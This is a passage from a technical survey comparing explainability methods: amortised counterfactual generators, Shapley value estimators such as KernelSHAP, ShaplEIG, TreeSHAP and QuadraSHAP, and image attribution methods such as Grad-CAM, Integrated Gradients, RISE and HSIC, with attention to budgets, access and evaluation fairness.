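CCHVAE still searches for every input after its training. An amortised method goes further and trains a generator that produces each counterfactual directly. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, train one without access to the explained model's gradients:

1. They train an autoencoder on the data and then leave it unchanged.
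2. A generator network receives the code of an input, the model's current prediction, the desired prediction and any constraints, such as a rule that age may not fall. It outputs a new code.
3. The autoencoder turns the new code into a record, and a further step enforces the constraints.
4. The explained model classifies the record. The reward is 1 if it gives the desired class and 0 otherwise.
5. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the generator's choices.
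6. The generator adjusts its weights to increase the critic's prediction, while keeping changes small and records typical.

The critic makes up for the missing gradients. A reward of 0 or 1 does not indicate how to adjust the generator's output, but the researchers can calculate the critic's gradients because it is their own network. Random noise in the generator's output during training gives the critic examples of both successes and failures. The procedure needs only predicted labels and a set of typical inputs, without their true outcomes.

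A label-only search on the loan model had no signal to guide its changes, whereas the generator learns from thousands of other applicants which changes lead to approval. It then proposes changes for the new applicant in a single pass, along with as many other applicants as fit in a batch.

The disadvantage of the single pass is that no search follows to correct a bad proposal. NICE can keep copying features until the decision flips, but a generator that proposes an income of 3.5 for the refused applicant has failed unless the user adds a search afterwards.

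CEL's global methods look for changes that work across a whole dataset, and their results show that sharing a change between people can lower the success rate. AReS looks for a single fixed change for everyone, and it succeeded for only 17% of people on the Adult dataset. GLOBE-CE shares a direction but lets the size of the change vary, and it succeeded for nearly everyone across CEL's datasets. A generator is more flexible than either method because it can propose a different change for each person.

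### The break-even number of explanations

Suppose training takes T seconds, each later explanation takes a seconds, and a competitor without training takes b seconds per explanation. After n explanations the totals are T + n × a and n × b. They are equal when

n = T / (b − a)

which is the training time divided by the time saved per explanation.

Suppose one method takes 600 seconds to train and 0.01 seconds per explanation, while a competitor needs no training but takes 2 seconds per explanation. Their total times are equal at 600 / 1.99, or about 302, explanations, and beyond that the trained method is faster overall.

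| Explanations | Amortised total | Competitor's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 601 s | 200 s |
| 302 | 603 s | 604 s |
| 1,000 | 610 s | 2,000 s |
| 10,000 | 700 s | 20,000 s |

If a benchmark timed only the explanations, the amortised method would appear 200 times faster. With training time included, it is about 3.3 times faster for a user with 1,000 cases and three times slower for a user with 100.

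The count starts again whenever the explained model changes, because the generator is trained for one particular model. A small lender that refuses ten applicants a week would take about 30 weeks to reach 302 explanations, and would never reach that number if it updated its model every quarter. The autoencoder depends only on the data, so the lender could keep it and repeat only the rest of the training.

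Waiting time sometimes matters more than total computing time. The lender can train the generator overnight, and each customer then waits 0.01 seconds instead of 2. The amortised method therefore shortens the wait from the first customer onwards, even if training it takes more computing time than it ever saves.

The same formula works for model calls, which matter more when the model is a paid service. The procedure of Samoilescu and colleagues uses two calls per training example, one for the original input and one for the generated record. Suppose training takes 10,000 batches of 100 examples, or two million calls, and each explanation then takes one call. NICE needs at most 105 calls per explanation on Adult, so the generator would break even with it after about 19,000 explanations at the earliest. The plain search with numerical gradients needs about 165,000 calls per explanation on the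 breast cancer data, so the generator would break even with that search after 13 explanations.

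## Shapley value estimators compared at an equal number of model calls

Researchers can measure the quality of Shapley value estimates, such as SHAP's, more directly than the quality of counterfactuals. Once they decide how to treat missing features, each Shapley value has one correct answer, so they don't need a proxy such as plausibility. They can give several estimators the same number of model calls and measure each one's error. This works well for methods that only query the model but less well for methods that read its structure, and it is meaningless if the methods treat missing features differently.

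### The value function and the formula

A Shapley value starts from a value function, v(S), which is the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. Game theorists call S a coalition and the features players. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the value function has to fill them in. For the refused loan applicant, with income 2 and savings 1, it might use the average applicant's income of 3 and savings of 2:

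| Known features | Input to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | income 3, savings 2 | 0.475 |
| Income | income 2, savings 2 | 0.354 |
| Savings | income 3, savings 1 | 0.426 |
| Both | income 2, savings 1 | 0.310 |

Learning the applicant's income lowers the score by 0.121 if the savings are unknown and by 0.116 if they are known. The Shapley value of income is the average of these two changes, −0.118. The same calculation gives −0.047 for savings. The two Shapley values sum to −0.165, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's.

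With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are in random order. In the loan example, both weights are one half.

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^n coalitions. The loan model takes four evaluations, a model with 20 features takes about a million, and one with 30 takes about a billion.

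A single evaluation of the value function v(S) can require more than one model call. If v(S) fills in the features missing from S with values from each of 30 background records in turn and averages the results, one evaluation takes 30 model calls. In some applications, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on only the features in S, so every evaluation requires training a model. A limit of 500 evaluations could therefore mean 500 model calls, 15,000 model calls or 500 trained models.

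### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes v. The estimate for each feature is its average change over many orders. For the loan applicant, adding income first gives −0.121 for income and −0.044 for savings. Adding savings first gives −0.116 and −0.049, and averaging the two orders gives the exact Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that one order and its reverse give the exact values for any number of features, provided that no more than two features interact at a time. With n features, the first order takes n + 1 evaluations of v and each later one takes n − 1, because the values for no features and for all features can be reused.

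KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It looks for attributions such that v with no features known, plus the attributions of the features in S, comes as close as possible to v(S). It weights the squared error for each coalition by

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. It also requires the attributions to add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. If the regression includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a random sample of coalitions, and each evaluation helps to estimate all n attributions at once. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the typical error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many samples.

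A benchmark should define its budget carefully, because an estimator's "sample size" may be far larger than the number of evaluations it needs. The numerical test used between 256 and 65,536 sampled coalitions for an example with four features, which has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. A program that stored its results would need just 16 evaluations to calculate the exact answer.

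### Error against budget

In an equal-budget comparison, researchers first calculate the exact Shapley values, then run every estimator with the same number of evaluations. They repeat the runs at many budgets and plot the mean squared error against the budget. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives three reasons for not comparing running times instead: they depend on the implementation, evaluating coalitions usually takes most of the time anyway, and an outside provider may charge for each call. The protocol is a form of matched access, since every estimator receives only the values of the coalitions it evaluates.

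Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, used this protocol to test whether an estimator does better if it chooses coalitions in the light of earlier results. Their method, ShaplEIG, works as follows:

1. It evaluates n + 1 initial coalitions.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every other coalition and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It calculates how much each candidate coalition would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.
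4. It evaluates the best candidate, refits the model and repeats.

The usual estimators draw coalitions from a distribution fixed in advance, which typically gives all coalitions of the same size the same probability. Rundel and colleagues expect their approach to help most when only a few players interact, because it can concentrate on those players.

They ran 15 games with 8 to 101 players. In some, the players were input features or patches of an image. In others, they were portions of the training data or settings of a learning algorithm. Each estimator could make up to 512 evaluations, and each game had 30 or 100 repetitions. The four established rivals were:

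- KernelSHAP
- permutation sampling
- Leverage SHAP, a regression like KernelSHAP with different sampling probabilities
- Regression MSR, which fits boosted trees to the coalition values and then corrects for the trees' errors

Rundel and colleagues used paired sampling for all four estimators, a refinement that evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, so the competing estimators were not tested in a weak form.

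ShaplEIG had the lowest error at every budget in most of the games. In the rest, another estimator had lower error only over short ranges of budgets, and never by much. Regression MSR was the only other estimator that sometimes performed about as well.

The share of coalitions that 512 evaluations can cover depends on the number of players. A game with 16 players has 65,536 coalitions, so 512 is under 1% of them. Four of the 15 games have only eight or nine players and therefore at most 512 coalitions. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP should also reach the exact answer at the end of the curves for these four games, so only the smaller budgets are informative there.

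Rundel and colleagues also tested whether the Gaussian process alone explained ShaplEIG's advantage by keeping it and changing only how the method picked coalitions. Picking at random was often much worse than ShaplEIG, and picking the coalition with the most uncertain value was often even worse than picking at random. Leverage SHAP's sampling probabilities did almost as well as ShaplEIG in some games, and in the largest games the alternatives were slightly ahead for the first 100 evaluations. Much of the advantage therefore comes from how ShaplEIG picks coalitions.

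Pelegrina and colleagues found a less stable ranking and concluded that no method dominates. Their method fits a simplified game in which at most k features interact, and uses that game's Shapley values as estimates. With k set to 3, it approached the exact values faster than KernelSHAP on four datasets (Adult, ImageNet, Wine and Big Five). KernelSHAP did better on Titanic and Breast Cancer, although the new method caught up once the budget was large enough. At very low budgets, the new method had a larger error than some of its rivals.

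The maximum budget partly determines which methods can be compared. With k = 3, the simplified game has n(n² + 5)/6 unknowns, and the method needs roughly that many evaluations to produce a unique answer. That is 469 for the 14 features of Adult and 696 for 16 players, so the method could not have been included in ShaplEIG's 16-player games, which allowed at most 512 evaluations.

### Costs that the evaluation count omits

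Refitting the Gaussian process takes up to about two minutes per iteration with 16 players or fewer, and up to about 25 minutes with around 100. The equal-budget plots do not include this time, which hardly matters if each evaluation takes an hour of training. But if an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, all 65,536 coalitions of a 16-player game take about 11 minutes, less time than six of ShaplEIG's slowest iterations at that size. Rundel and colleagues therefore recommend the method for large games only when evaluations are slow.

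Like amortised methods, ShaplEIG has a break-even point. If it reaches a given accuracy with half as many evaluations as another estimator, it saves computing time only when one evaluation takes longer than the overhead of one iteration.

The count also leaves out waiting time. The four established estimators can choose their coalitions in advance and evaluate them in parallel, whereas ShaplEIG needs each result before it can choose the next coalition. If each evaluation took an hour of training and the researcher had 100 machines, any of the four would finish 512 evaluations in about six hours. With 16 players, ShaplEIG could run its first 17 evaluations together, but would have to run the other 495 one at a time, which would take nearly three weeks.

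### L-Shapley and budgets that cannot match

Some methods cannot stop at an arbitrary number of evaluations. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* when they compared methods for explaining neural networks that classify molecules. The players are a molecule's atoms, and the value function replaces the features of unknown atoms with the average over the molecule.

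GraphSHAP-IQ uses a molecule's bonds and the number of layers in the network to reduce the number of model calls. In a two-layer network, the representation of an atom depends only on atoms within two bonds of it. If the network combines these representations linearly at the end, a group of atoms can interact only if they all lie within one such neighbourhood, so GraphSHAP-IQ skips the groups that don't. In its developers' test on a molecule with 30 atoms, it calculated the exact values with 7,693 model calls instead of about a billion.

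Muschalik and colleagues gave the rival methods the same number of calls as GraphSHAP-IQ, but could not do so for L-Shapley, which evaluates every coalition within a neighbourhood of each atom and can be adjusted only by changing the neighbourhood's size. If a neighbourhood grows from four atoms to eight, the number of coalitions in it rises from 16 to 256, with nothing in between. Muschalik and colleagues therefore let L-Shapley run until it first exceeded the budget and used those estimates, so it always had more calls than GraphSHAP-IQ. It still performed poorly, so the mismatch does not weaken the case against it.

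Permutation sampling has the opposite problem, because it must finish each order it starts. With 30 atoms it may leave up to 28 calls unused, which is negligible in a budget of 7,693 calls but could matter in a budget of 60.

Even if all the methods made exactly the same number of model calls, their access would differ, because GraphSHAP-IQ uses information about which interactions are impossible and the standard estimators don't. Muschalik and colleagues partly corrected for this by running versions of the standard estimators that set the impossible interactions to zero. For interactions between atoms, this made all of them except permutation sampling substantially more accurate and faster. It cannot help with ordinary Shapley values, because any single atom may affect the prediction.

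### TreeSHAP reads the tree instead of sampling

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for decision trees and forests without sampling coalitions. Its path-dependent version computes v(S) by walking down the tree. At each split, it follows the input's branch if the feature is in S; otherwise, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way.

Suppose a tree gives a score of 0.3 for incomes up to 3.2 and 0.6 above that, and 60% of the training applicants were in the lower group. With nothing known, the value is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42. Once the refused applicant's income is known, it is 0.3. Income therefore gets −0.12 and savings get 0. TreeSHAP needs no model calls for this, because the tree already stores every number in the calculation.

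In a larger tree, v(S) is a sum over the leaves, and each leaf's term depends only on the features tested on the path to it. A leaf behind five splits involves at most five features, even if the dataset has 100. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) state in *QuadraSHAP* that the number of steps in the original TreeSHAP is proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the number of features on a path. With 1,000 leaves and ten features per path, that is about 100,000 steps, compared with 2^100 coalitions for 100 features.

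Part of this speed comes from the algorithm rather than from access to the trees. On forests with 1,000 leaves and 100 features, Mohammadi and colleagues timed TreeSHAP at 1.4 milliseconds per explanation and the shapiq library's tree explainer, which also reads the trees, at 576 milliseconds.

TreeSHAP's speed advantage over KernelSHAP also depends on access, because TreeSHAP reads the tree's splits directly while KernelSHAP has to infer their effects from repeated model calls. A consumer organisation that can only send applications to a bank's model cannot run TreeSHAP. The tree also stores the share of training data that went down each branch, so anyone who receives the tree gets some information about the training data. TreeSHAP doesn't belong on a plot of error against model calls, since it would sit at zero calls and, in principle, zero error. At equal access, TreeSHAP can be compared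 with other methods that read the tree, and KernelSHAP with other sampling methods.

Rounding errors can also build up in very deep trees and make TreeSHAP inexact. On text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep, Mohammadi and colleagues found that the sum of TreeSHAP's attributions differed from the correct total by about a billion, even though the models output probabilities. This did not happen on a forest with a maximum depth of 20. A benchmark that timed TreeSHAP and assumed it was exact would have missed the error.

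### The timings for QuadraSHAP

QuadraSHAP, the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, extends the idea to any model that is a sum of products with one factor per feature. Trees have this form, and so do some kernel methods and survival models. For one such product, let u_j be the factor for feature j when it is known and a_j the factor when it is missing. The Shapley value is then

φ_i = (u_i − a_i) × ∫ Π [ (1 − t) × a_j + t × u_j ] dt

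where the product covers every feature except i and t runs from 0 to 1. The sum over all coalitions has become a single integral. A computer can solve it exactly from about n/2 values of t, and almost exactly from far fewer. The method needs the factors themselves, so it requires access to the model's internals.

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Mohammadi and colleagues compare QuadraSHAP with two sampling estimators, KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP, on text classifiers with 5,000 features. All three methods used the same 30 background texts. The table gives the median time per text in seconds and KernelSHAP's typical error as a share of the largest attribution.

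| Dataset | QuadraSHAP (GPU) | KernelSHAP (CPU) | SamplingSHAP (CPU) | KernelSHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.29 | 9.07 | 0.85 | 26% |
| SST-2 | 0.68 | 19.72 | 1.63 | 12% |
| SMS spam | 0.21 | 3.22 | 0.41 | 43% |
| Emotion | 0.35 | 10.81 | 1.00 | 10% |

QuadraSHAP's errors were below one millionth of the largest attribution. Its speed advantage is harder to judge because it ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and the other estimators did not. In a separate test on the same classifiers, with a different value function, QuadraSHAP was 3.4 to 4.8 times slower on an ordinary processor than on a GPU. If the slowdown were the same here, QuadraSHAP would still be roughly four to nine times faster than KernelSHAP, but slower than SamplingSHAP on all four datasets.

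The budget was also small for the task, since KernelSHAP used 1,000 samples and a plain regression on that many cannot determine 5,000 attributions. Leaving out words that occur in neither the text nor the background helps, but Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that neither sampling method resolved the attributions at this budget. If the square-root rule holds, reducing KernelSHAP's error on Emotion from 10% to 1% would take 100 times as many samples, or about 18 minutes per text. The table therefore probably understates QuadraSHAP's advantage for a user who needs accurate values and has access to the model's internals.

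The times also exclude training the model, converting it to another format and constructing the explainer. This matters most in a comparison of tree explainers on GPUs. For a tree with 16,384 leaves, QuadraSHAP explained ten inputs in 1.95 milliseconds, while Quadrature-TreeSHAP took 121.8 milliseconds. The two methods use essentially the same mathematics, but QuadraSHAP prepares its version of the tree once, before timing starts, and keeps it on the GPU, while Quadrature-TreeSHAP's software rebuilds and transfers its version during every timed call. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the gap to such differences in implementation and do not claim a better algorithm. Part of the 62-fold advantage would disappear for a user who explains a single batch.

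The reported 0.36 seconds per explanation for the largest model, a survival model with 396,065 features, includes the time spent choosing how many values of t to use. It excludes warm-up runs and the time spent calculating those values and their weights. Excluding that calculation is fairly harmless because the method needed at most 53 values and can reuse them for other patients.

### Data access can change the correct answer

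KernelSHAP and other sampling methods usually fill in missing features with values from background records, independently of the known features. This gives the interventional value function. The conditional value function instead averages the prediction over cases that match the input on the known features. The two can give different Shapley values for the same model and input.

Suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, which is an exact copy of x1 in the data. Both features equal 1 for the input, and the baseline is 0.

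| Known features | Replaced independently | Conditioned on the known feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the row where x2 alone is known. Independent replacement sets x1 to 0, so the model returns 0. Conditioning sets x1 to 1, because x1 is always 1 when x2 is 1, so the model returns 1. With independent replacement, x1 raises the value by 1 whether it comes first or second, so x1 gets an attribution of 1 and x2 gets 0. With conditioning, whichever feature comes first raises the value by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half.

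An algorithm with only the model and the baseline can calculate the attributions 1 and 0. It cannot calculate one half each, however many calls it makes, because the model contains no information about whether x2 is a copy. It needs data or someone who knows how the features are related to do that.

Neither answer is wrong. Someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses should prefer 1 and 0, and someone who wants to know which inputs carry information about the prediction may prefer the halves. Independent replacement has the drawback of testing the model on a case that never occurs (x1 = 1 with x2 = 0). Conditioning gives credit to a feature the model ignores, which could be seriously misleading if that feature were gender.

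Mayer and Wüthrich name this choice as a main reason why TreeSHAP usually gives different results from the sampling methods. Suppose a tree splits on income first and then on savings. If only income is known, path-dependent TreeSHAP weights each savings branch by its share of the training applicants on the same side of the income split, while KernelSHAP normally draws savings from all the background applicants. Path-dependent TreeSHAP conditions only on the tree's splits, so if a tree splits only on x1, it also gives x1 the whole attribution and x1's copy nothing. Muschalik and colleagues note that TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, which uses a background dataset. That version, with the same background records, is the appropriate one to compare with KernelSHAP.

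The attributions also depend on the choice of background. If the loan model's value function replaced missing features with values from an approved applicant with income 4 and savings 1, instead of with the averages, the refused applicant's savings would get an attribution of 0 instead of −0.047, and income would get −0.240 instead of −0.118.

Rundel and colleagues and Pelegrina and colleagues avoid the problem by having all their estimators query the same coalition values. Otherwise, an error curve can be badly misleading. If a benchmark took one half each as the true attributions for the feature and its copy, and tested KernelSHAP with independent replacement, both attributions would be off by 0.5. The mean squared error would stay at 0.25 at any budget, even if KernelSHAP calculated its own target quantity exactly. The errors of two methods are therefore comparable only if both use the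 same value function.

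## Image attribution methods compared on the same network layers

Researchers usually draw an attribution for an image as a heat map, in which each pixel's colour shows its contribution to the score of one class, such as "school bus". Most heat-map methods do not estimate Shapley values, so benchmarks have no exact answer to measure their errors against and rely on indirect tests. The methods also differ in how much of the network they explain. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, showed that this difference had distorted earlier comparisons. Two gradient methods that had seemed much worse than the popular method Grad-CAM roughly matched it when all three methods explained the same layers.

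### How four methods produce a heat map

An image network passes the picture through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers (activations) that respond to patterns such as edges or, in later layers, wheels and faces. The maps get coarser with depth, and a classification head turns the last stack into class scores.

The input-gradient method (Saliency) runs one backward pass and colours each pixel by the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel. Its maps tend to be noisy, and it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 1 scores 0.9997, almost entirely because of the income, but the slope for income is only 0.00014. A common variant, Input × Gradient, multiplies each slope by the pixel's value.

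Integrated Gradients deals with the levelling-off by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image:

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the image, b is the baseline, f is the class score and α runs from 0 to 1. With the average applicant as the baseline, the refused loan applicant's attributions match the earlier Shapley values to three decimals. A program has to approximate the integral. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) report in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that this usually takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations, compared with one for Input × Gradient. They also prove that, with an all-zero baseline, the two methods agree on common networks without bias terms (the constants that each layer adds).

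Grad-CAM works at a late layer, normally the last convolutional one. It gives each feature map k a single weight, the average gradient of the class score y over all positions in the map:

weight_k = average over positions of ∂y/∂A_k

It then multiplies each map A_k by its weight, adds up the results, keeps the positive part and stretches it to the size of the image. It needs the activations and gradients at that layer, but not the gradients at the input.

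RISE needs only the model's output scores. It makes many copies of the image, hides random parts of each behind a coarse mask, and colours each pixel by the average class score of the copies in which it was visible. If copies that show a wheel average 0.6 for "school bus" and copies that show a patch of sky average 0.4, the wheel gets a higher value in the heatmap.

| Method | What it uses | Part of the network it normally explains |
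|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | gradients at the input | all of it |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients at many blended images | all of it |
| Grad-CAM | activations and gradients at a late layer | the classification head |
| RISE | scores for masked images | all of it |

### A grid with known correct regions

Explaining the head alone is easier than explaining the whole network, because the convolutional layers have already detected features such as wheels and faces. Rao and colleagues therefore split each network at a chosen layer and ran every method on the layers after it, treating the activations at the split as the input. They call this ML-Att, for multi-layer attribution. They applied it at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, then checked the trends across the full depth of the networks.

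To score the maps, they used a test called the Grid Pointing Game, which joins four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid. The network classifies each image alone with at least 99% confidence. For each class, the score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell:

localisation = positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

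A map that spreads its heat evenly scores 0.25, and a perfect map scores 1.

A low score does not always mean that the method is wrong. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use the second dog's fur as evidence for the first breed. Rao and colleagues designed a stricter test, DiFull, to rule this out. The network processes each cell separately and has a separate head for each one, so pixels in the other three cells cannot affect a head's output, and any attribution to them is an error. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight every example of a class, whether or not the network used it.

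The study covers 12 methods and seven convolutional networks: VGG11, VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. All seven networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each method produced 2,000 attributions per test. Besides the four methods above and Input × Gradient, the most important are Occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and records the change in score. LRP starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions.

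### Which differences disappeared

Rao and colleagues report the localisation scores as box plots, so the table describes them in words.

| Method | Grid game, input layer | Grid game, last layer | DiFull, usual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | poor, noisy | about level with Grad-CAM | near perfect |
| Input gradient | poor, noisy | still poor | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | median below 0.25 | high | marks both copies of the class |
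| Occlusion | good for about half the grids | much better | near perfect |
| LRP | high | high | near perfect |
| RISE | good for about half the grids | slightly better | noisy |

The usual comparison applies Grad-CAM at the last layer and Integrated Gradients at the input, and Grad-CAM performs far better. When both are applied at the last layer, they perform about equally. Grad-CAM does worse than a uniform heatmap when applied at the input. Most of the large gap in the usual comparison therefore comes from the difference in layers.

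The plain gradient still performed poorly when the methods were compared on the same layers. In most of these networks, the last convolutional layer feeds directly into an averaging step, so every position in a feature map has the same gradient and the heat map is flat. Input × Gradient avoids this by multiplying the gradient by the activations, which vary across positions.

LRP also kept its lead, but that lead depends on the settings. The best version passes on only positive contributions in most layers, and the localisation score counts only positive attribution. When Rao and colleagues let negative contributions count almost equally, LRP localised poorly, particularly at the input. They also built a network with an extra layer in which two neurons collect the activations of all the disconnected cells and cancel each other out. This layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but LRP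 then assigns nearly all its attribution to cells that cannot affect the score. A high localisation score is therefore rather weak evidence that LRP reflects what the network computes.

Grad-CAM makes this mistake on DiFull because it gives each feature map a single weight. If two cells contain the same kind of butterfly, the same maps respond to both, so Grad-CAM cannot give one cell less weight even though only the other affects the score.

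Comparing methods at the same layer gives them the same task but does not equalise access to the model. To run RISE at the last layer, a researcher must mask that layer's activations and feed them into the network's head, which an outside user of a closed model cannot do.

### Depth and resolution

A method applied at a later layer explains less of the network and produces a coarser map. Rao and colleagues partly separated these two effects by blurring the Integrated Gradients map at the input. With a wide enough blur, Integrated Gradients still explained the whole network but localised better on VGG19 than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also made the two methods' scores on individual grids more alike, raising their rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152. Resolution therefore accounts for much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over Integrated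 Gradients. Blurring helped Input × Gradient much less on networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer methods. In its pointing game, LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions, lost most of their advantage when the researchers compared all the maps on a common grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares. The leading methods' scores also moved closer together. One of the paper's own LRP variants localised best on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them, so LRP's strength is not limited to convolutional networks.

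*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024), an earlier study of transformers, tested the effect of depth almost directly by applying Input × Gradient at the first layer and at the last, where the same formula is called HiResCAM. On average across seven models, the last layer scored higher on a segmentation measure that rewards attribution to the labelled object (48.5 against 39.9) and on a deletion measure (34.2 against 30.7), though it led on deletion in only four of the seven models.

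Mehri and colleagues also found that several operations in transformers unbalance the gradients, and they proposed a correction that leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The correction raised the first-layer method to 54.8 on segmentation and 45.1 on deletion, a larger gain than the uncorrected method got from moving to the last layer. A gradient method may therefore perform poorly on a transformer because of how it uses the gradients, not because they lack information.

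RISE's ranking has changed more. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 methods, nearly the same list as in the 2023 study, on five ImageNet models. They added random noise to each image many times and kept only the pixels that reliably stayed among the most or least important. LRP and RISE offered the best trade-offs between robustness, localisation and faithfulness to the model.

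RISE's improvement is probably partly due to the new scoring rule. Small amounts of noise change a coarse map less than a fine one, so a test that discards unstable pixels favours coarse methods. The 2023 study also used only 1,000 masks per image for RISE, which may have been too few.

The choice of heat map can change which models rank highest. *CBM-Bench* (2026) compares concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts, such as "red beak", and then use them to predict the class. It ranked six of these models by how much of each concept's heat map fell on the correct part of the object, using several methods to produce the maps. One was Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a late-layer map with an input-level one. Its ranking had a correlation with the Input × Gradient ranking of −0.26 on a dataset of labelled object parts and −0.03 on a dataset of birds. With only six models,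 a few changes in rank can shift these correlations a lot. Under every method tested, accurately predicted concepts were often poorly localised.

### HSIC: agreement with a 13,000-pass reference

Score-only methods need many model calls. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, tried to reduce the number with a statistic called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Their method divides the image into 49 patches, blacks out each patch with a probability of one half, and repeats this for p masked copies. For each patch it calculates

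HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (p − 1)²

The matrix K records which pairs of copies have the patch in the same state, L records which pairs have similar class scores, and H subtracts the averages. The result is high if copies with the patch in the same state also tend to get similar scores. In theory, HSIC needs p calls to reach the same precision that Sobol, an earlier score-only method, reaches with p × (49 + 2) calls, or 51 times as many.

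Novello and colleagues ran HSIC, Sobol and RISE with 13,000 forward passes (model calls) on 100 ImageNet photographs and treated the results as references. They then ran the methods with fewer passes and measured the rank correlation between each method's new results and its reference. HSIC approached its reference much faster than the other two.

This is weaker evidence than an error curve for Shapley values, because the reference is not a known correct answer. The experiment appears to compare each method with its own long run, so it measures how quickly the method converges, and a method can converge quickly to a misleading map. The long runs may also not have converged. If the RISE map is still noisy after 13,000 passes, even an accurate shorter run would not fully match it.

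The same paper therefore also compares the methods on two faithfulness tests. Deletion blanks out pixels from the most important to the least and measures how quickly the class score falls. A faster fall gives a lower result, which is better. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a higher result is better. The table gives the ResNet50 results and the time per explanation.

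| Method | Access | Deletion | Insertion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | gradients | 0.158 | 0.357 | 0.36 s |
| Input × Gradient | gradients | 0.153 | 0.363 | 0.02 s |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 | 1.02 s |
| Grad-CAM++ | late layer | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.13 s |
| LIME | scores | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.48 s |
| KernelSHAP | scores | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.10 s |
| Sobol | scores | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 s |
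| RISE | scores | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 s |
| HSIC, 764 passes | scores | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 s |
| HSIC, 1,536 passes | scores | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 s |

HSIC had the best deletion scores on ResNet50 and VGG16. Integrated Gradients scored best on EfficientNet, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored best on MobileNet. HSIC with 764 passes was nearly nine times faster than RISE and slightly faster than Integrated Gradients. The times partly reflect the software, though. The input gradient took 16 times as long as Input × Gradient, although each needs only one backward pass.

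### GEEX: estimating gradients from 5,000 queries

GEEX, the method that *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* proposes, imitates Integrated Gradients without access to the network. For each query, it picks a random point on the path from the baseline to the image, adds random noise to every pixel and obtains the class score. It then estimates the slope for each pixel as

slope ≈ average of (score × noise) / (noise variance)

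A pixel's estimated slope is positive if copies in which the pixel is brighter tend to score higher. As in Integrated Gradients, the attribution is the slope multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

Each query provides some information about all the pixels at once. An ordinary numerical gradient needs two calls per value, or about 536,000 calls for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, to get the slopes at just one point on the path. GEEX and RISE each used 5,000 queries for a whole explanation in this comparison. The table shows the average proportional fall in the class score as pixels are removed in order of importance, so higher is better here.

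| Dataset and replacement for deleted pixels | Integrated Gradients | GEEX | RISE | SmoothGrad | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, black | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.884 | 0.309 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.840 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet, blurred image | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.378 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet, random noise | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.743 |

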